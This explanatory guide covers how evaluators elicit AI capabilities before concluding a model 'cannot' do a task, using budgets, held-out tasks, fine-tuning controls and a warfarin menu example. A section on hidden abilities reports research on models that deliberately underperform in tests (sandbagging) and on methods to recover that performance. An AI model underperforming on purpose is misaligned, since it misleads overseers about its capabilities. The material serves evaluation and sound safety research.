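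Cost can change the decision to use a manual or notes even when success rates don't. Dividing the cost per attempt by the success rate gives the cost per solved task. For GPT-5.2 on the new tasks of Gloaguen and colleagues, that cost rose from about 58 cents without a context file to 84 cents with a model-written one. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, skills lowered it from $2.05 to about $1.30 because the agent wasted less money on failed attempts. A manual for the dietitian's model would probably be worth its cost if it contained the clinic's own limits on vitamin K, but much less so if it only explained that spinach is rich in the vitamin.

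## Decide how much testing supports saying that a model cannot

A model that still fails after reminders, supplied facts, a manual and its own notes may lack the capability, or the evaluator may have stopped testing too soon. Because there is always another prompt to try, "the model cannot do this" means only that this version of the model did not do the task with these prompts, tools and budget in this many attempts. Evaluators call the effort to bring out what a model can do "elicitation".

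Whether a model can do a task may depend on the version tested as well as the effort put into testing. Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, two successive versions of its model Mythos Preview. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer version was the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks. If testers had concluded from the older version that Mythos Preview could not complete both ranges, that conclusion would have been wrong for the newer version, although both had the same name.

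How much testing is enough depends on the consequences of a wrong conclusion. A dietitian who wrongly concludes that a model can't plan menus loses a useful tool. A developer who wrongly concludes that a model can't carry out a cyberattack may release it with too few safeguards, and an attacker may then put far more effort into getting it to work than the tester did. The AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens per attempt and 30 percent with 50 million. That difference could change a decision about release.

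### Elicitation in order of cost

| Step | What the evaluator changes | What a failure still leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Clearer instructions, reminders, topic cues, worked examples | The task may need more computation than a direct answer allows |
| Thinking | A higher setting for how long the model reasons | The model may succeed only occasionally |
| More samples | Many attempts at each task | The model may need exact calculation or outside information |
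| Tools | A calculator, a command line, a search engine | The model may lose track of a long task |
| Agent software | A program that helps the model plan, check its work and summarise earlier steps | The weights may hold the skill in a form that no prompt has reached |
| Fine-tuning | Further training on examples of the task | The examples or training settings may have been poor |

The order is rough, since giving a model a calculator can cost less than letting it think for an hour. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

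Success with a nutrient calculator doesn't show that a model can plan a menu without help. But a test of what a determined user could achieve with the model should include the calculator, because the user could add one too. Testers who take more samples must again control for lucky guesses.

### When a larger budget stops helping

McFadyen and colleagues measured how much evaluations with ordinary budgets understate what models can do. They gave models millions of tokens per attempt, summarised earlier work when the context filled up, and let models submit more than one answer. The table compares the usual budget for five benchmarks with the larger one. The last column shows the gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget, which puts the benchmarks on the same scale.

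| Benchmark | Budget in tokens | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

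McFadyen and colleagues say both software benchmarks have little headroom beyond the usual budget. But the gain on TerminalBench is small mostly because the budget increased only a little, and its value in the last column is close to FrontierMath's. Their plateau test supports this, since all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, some of the flatness may come from the broken tasks that OpenAI found, which a larger budget would not fix.

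These gains also measure whether a model can reach a correct answer, which may not be the answer a user would receive, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was right. In half the runs, the model received feedback after each submission on whether it was correct. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 without it.

To decide whether a curve has levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score y at the full budget with the score at half of it:

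g = (y(full) − y(half)) / log₁₀ 2

They call growth weak when g is below 1 point per tenfold increase in budget, which means that doubling the budget added less than 0.3 points. The rule is easy to apply, but detecting such a small gain requires a large test. Their FrontierMath set had 12 problems, each attempted five times in each feedback condition, so one extra success in a condition would add 1.7 points. A "plateau" there means that no run first succeeded in the second half of the budget. Even if the 60 runs in a condition were independent, zero late successes would be compatible with a true gain of almost 5 points from doubling the budget.

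A flat curve can also come from the set-up, because a step limit, a timeout or poor summaries of earlier work can stop an agent from using the tokens it has. An evaluator who finds a flat curve should read some of the last steps before the budget ran out to see whether the agent was still making progress, repeating itself or stuck on a tool.

Whether a model appears able to complete a cyber task can depend on its token limit. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8 percent of tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. It also reports that leading models completed tasks that would take a skilled person about 2 hours 80 percent of the time with 2.5 million tokens, and reached the same success rate on 14-hour tasks with 50 million. Models run out of tokens first on the longest tasks, so a low limit hides the successes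 that matter most for risk. If scores are still rising with the token limit when the test stops, the institute treats the final score as a lower bound.

Large budgets are expensive mainly because evaluators repeat the runs. A run with a 50-million-token limit cost the institute about $10 on average, so 100 tasks with five attempts each would cost about $5,000. The security company Irregular, which worked with the institute, suggests choosing the budget with the lowest cost per success, but this can understate what a model can do. Suppose an attempt costs $2 at a small budget and succeeds 20 percent of the time, and costs $10 at a large one and succeeds 30 percent of the time. The cost per success rises from $10 to $33, so the rule would select the small budget and miss a third of the successes possible with the large one. For a "cannot" verdict, the evaluator should keep raising the budget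 until the success rate stops rising or the cost exceeds what any realistic user would pay.

### Separate the tasks used for tuning from the tasks used for the verdict

The AI Security Institute's protocol starts with a baseline, to show what each technique adds, and a pilot study, to find faults before the expensive runs begin. It also requires researchers to keep test material out of the tuning and to report techniques that didn't help. These negative results matter more here than in most experiments because they are the evidence for the claim that a model cannot do something.

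Testing many prompts on the same tasks and reporting the best one exaggerates what the model can do. Suppose 20 prompts each have a true success rate of 50 percent and their results are independent. On 50 tasks, the best prompt will score about 63 percent by luck. In practice the results are correlated, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), a guide from government evaluators in ten jurisdictions, calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the tasks into three sets with no overlap: two to five tasks for exploring by hand, 70 to 80 percent for tuning, and 20 to 30 percent for the final result. Evaluators should record every setting they tried and discarded, and should check early results against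 published scores in case a provider is serving a degraded version of the model.

The guide describes the percentages as a rule of thumb, and a "cannot" verdict may need different ones. If a quarter of 200 tasks are kept for the final test and the model fails all 50, its success rate on such tasks could still be almost 6 percent. Keeping 150 would lower that upper limit to 2 percent but leave fewer tasks for finding a good prompt.

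METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published example guidelines that tell evaluators what to do with the failures they find. METR divides them into three kinds:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that works on nearly any task. The agent software may cut off the instructions, or the model may submit an answer unchecked with most of its budget left.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea.
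- Tradeoffs have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens on a long task but needs the checking on a delicate one.

The evaluator works on the development tasks until no spurious failures remain and they have either addressed every major type of failure, or addressed the five most important types and found that new ones keep appearing. On the test tasks, the evaluator may still fix spurious failures but not real ones. Someone then reads every failed test run and records why it failed, so that an outsider can check the labels.

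The guidelines also ask evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and suggest that another team try to do so later. That second attempt is the most useful part for concluding that a model cannot do a task, because a team that has run out of ideas can't tell whether another team would find an improvement. "The top five" is a judgement about effort, not a statistical threshold. METR cautions that it hadn't yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed that the three kinds of failure behave as described.

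Official practice was still developing in 2026. NIST, the US standards agency, asked for comments until 31 March on a draft guide, described in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The AI Security Institute now tests leading models at several compute budgets and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", at which more compute no longer lets models complete harder tasks. The institute wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it had a long way to go before it could claim to draw out nearly everything a motivated user could.

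### Fine-tuning as a test

When prompts, tools and large budgets all fail, the evaluator can train the model on examples of the task. Unlike the earlier steps, training changes the weights, so if the model then succeeds, training may have made an existing capability usable or taught the model something new.

The score before training can't settle this, as Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out, because a hidden capability and an absent one can both start at zero. They propose measuring how much the model had to learn from the examples:

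EDL = Σ loss(i) − n × final loss

Here loss(i) is how badly the model predicts the answer to example i just before training on it, n is the number of examples, and the final loss is the trained model's average loss on new examples. When the losses are measured in bits, EDL estimates how many bits of generally useful information the training added.

Suppose two models start by guessing among four options, a loss of 2 bits per question, and after 100 examples both have a loss of 0.5 bits on new questions. The first reaches that level after four examples, so its EDL is 4 × 1.5, or 6 bits. The second improves steadily over all 100 and averages 0.75 bits above its final loss, so its EDL is 75 bits. The first model probably already had most of what it needed, while the second had to learn it.

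Experiments support the idea that revealing a capability takes much less than teaching one. *Bits That Count* reports that when a model already has a capability, a few bits in a single example can often produce a large fraction of the model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* finds that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can close up to half the gap between an untuned model and a fully fine-tuned one. For single facts, *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) reports that models taught the identifiers of medical terms learned an identifier more accurately if they already showed some hidden knowledge of it.

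Fast learning isn't proof, however. A model may improve after a few examples because it has learned to reply with a single letter, and Donoway and colleagues show that learning a format alone produces an early improvement. In the experiments with fictional capitals, training on wrong answers was enough to teach a model how to respond to a type of request. Three controls make a fine-tuning result easier to interpret.

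The evaluator should train separate copies of the model on, say, 1, 4, 16 and 64 examples and report the score for each. A large improvement after one or four examples is better evidence that the model already had the capability than the same improvement after thousands.

**Training examples can leave out the content being tested.** The dietitian's model could be trained on menus for patients whose drugs have other food interactions, with no mention of warfarin or vitamin K. If the model then plans safely for warfarin, it can't have learned that interaction from the examples. They may have taught it to look for interactions, so the result would show that the model had the knowledge stored, but not that it noticed the risk before training.

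The evaluator gives the same training to **a comparison model known to lack the capability**. If the share of safe menus rises from 10 to 70 percent in the tested model and from 10 to 25 percent in the comparison model, then what the examples teach any model explains only 15 points of the tested model's 60-point gain. The other 45 points need another explanation, and one possibility is that the tested model learns faster in general. The evaluator could measure that difference in learning speed by teaching both models invented drug interactions, which neither can have known.

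Developers have a practical reason to avoid fine-tuning when they test capabilities. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* notes that developers can test many capabilities by prompting one "helpful-only" model, a version without the usual refusals. They have to repeat fine-tuning for each capability.

### Which methods recover a known hidden ability

Nobody knows everything an ordinary model can do, so it is hard to tell whether an elicitation method has missed an ability. Researchers therefore build models with an ability they can verify but ordinary prompts don't bring out.

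In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues compared several methods on such models. According to a summary of the paper, fine-tuning worked best, putting worked examples in the prompt did moderately well, and activation steering, which pushes the model's internal states in a chosen direction, didn't work.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, used models of this kind as stand-ins for models that might deliberately underperform in a test. Prompting was unreliable, but training on a single correct demonstration of the test task recovered full performance in every model with a hidden ability. Training on demonstrations of other tasks did not do this. So although the training examples in the second control above should differ from the test in content, they should still be examples of the same kind of task.

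The same training sometimes improved models that weren't hiding anything. Testers who didn't know which models were hiding something classified only two of five correctly, even when they could use this training. Training is therefore a good way to find out what a model can do, but improvement afterward is weak evidence about why the model failed before.

Later work changed the conclusion about internal methods. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) changed internal states more precisely and recovered 94 to 101 percent of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions in eleven models, about as much as fine-tuning did. Adding random noise did not recover it. Their method needs a few examples of the model performing well, which an evaluator facing a complete failure may not have, and it didn't restore one kind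 of model that had been altered more deeply.

An ability that researchers have hidden on purpose may also be easier to recover than one that never became usable in ordinary training, and Taylor and colleagues give a similar warning. These studies are therefore better for ruling methods out than for certifying them. If a method can't find an ability that is known to be there, its failure to find one in an ordinary model is weak evidence that the ability is missing.

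### Old models and weak elicitation in published research

Many published claims about what AI cannot do rest on much less effort than this. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched 112,303 records and found 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education, scientific reasoning and other applied fields. They used an index that combines many benchmarks to compare the best model each paper tested with the strongest model publicly available at the time of testing.

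The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap grew by about 4 points a year. An estimated 52.5 percent of abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Among papers on reasoning models with full text available, only 21.2 percent stated whether reasoning was on or off. Readers of the other papers can't tell whether a model failed because reasoning was off.

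The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Only 18.4 percent of the full texts gave a date for the tests, so the researchers estimated most dates. In the 746 papers that stated a date and used a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points, a third of the main figure. It may be smaller because papers that report dates also use newer models, or because the estimated dates were too late. A language model classified the papers, mostly from titles and abstracts, because checking so many by hand was too expensive.

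In their audit, Gringras and Salahshoor found that many abstracts extend a result from one model and one set-up to systems that the paper didn't test. They didn't rerun any of the tests, so the audit doesn't show that the reported failures would disappear with a newer model or better elicitation. They also stress that a paper can use an old model and still be right.

### A template for the verdict

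Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist covering details such as the model version, test date, reasoning setting and tools. A "cannot" verdict also needs to be reported with the failed attempts and a statement of what would change the evaluator's mind. The invented example below assumes that the model shows it knows about vitamin K when asked, which leaves open whether it can keep the amount steady.

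| Item | Warfarin example |
|---|---|
| Claim | By prompting alone and without a calculator, this model version cannot keep daily vitamin K within 20 percent of a patient's usual intake for seven days in at least 90 percent of menus |
| Conditions tried | Default prompt, matched retry, reminder, topic cue, stated fact, two worked examples, highest thinking setting, and a second pass to check the menu |
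| Not tried | Fine-tuning |
| Budget | Three working days, 12 prompts tuned on 30 patients, one final menu for each of 50 new patients, up to 50,000 tokens per menu |
| Default score | 4 of 50 (8 percent) |
| Best score under the claim | 19 of 50 (38 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 26 to 52), using the stated fact, highest thinking setting and second pass |
| Rescued and harmed items | 16 rescued and 1 harmed, compared with the default |
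| Score outside the claim | 46 of 50 (92 percent) with a nutrient calculator |
| Effect of a larger budget | Doubling the limit on the tuning patients added no safe menus |
| Result that would overturn the verdict | At least 41 safe menus for 50 new patients, with a prompt fixed in advance and no calculator |

The last row is based on the 90 percent in the claim. A model with a 90 percent success rate would produce 40 or fewer safe menus out of 50 only about 2 percent of the time. A count of 19 safe menus is therefore strong evidence against that rate, but a count of 41 would not be.

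The claim leaves out fine-tuning because the evaluator didn't try it. It also leaves out the calculator, though the dietitian would probably care most about that row. The 46 safe menus suggest the model can choose suitable foods but has trouble with the arithmetic, so the clinic should add the calculator before it pays for training. With only 50 patients, the interval for that score runs from 81 to 97 percent, and someone still has to check the menus.
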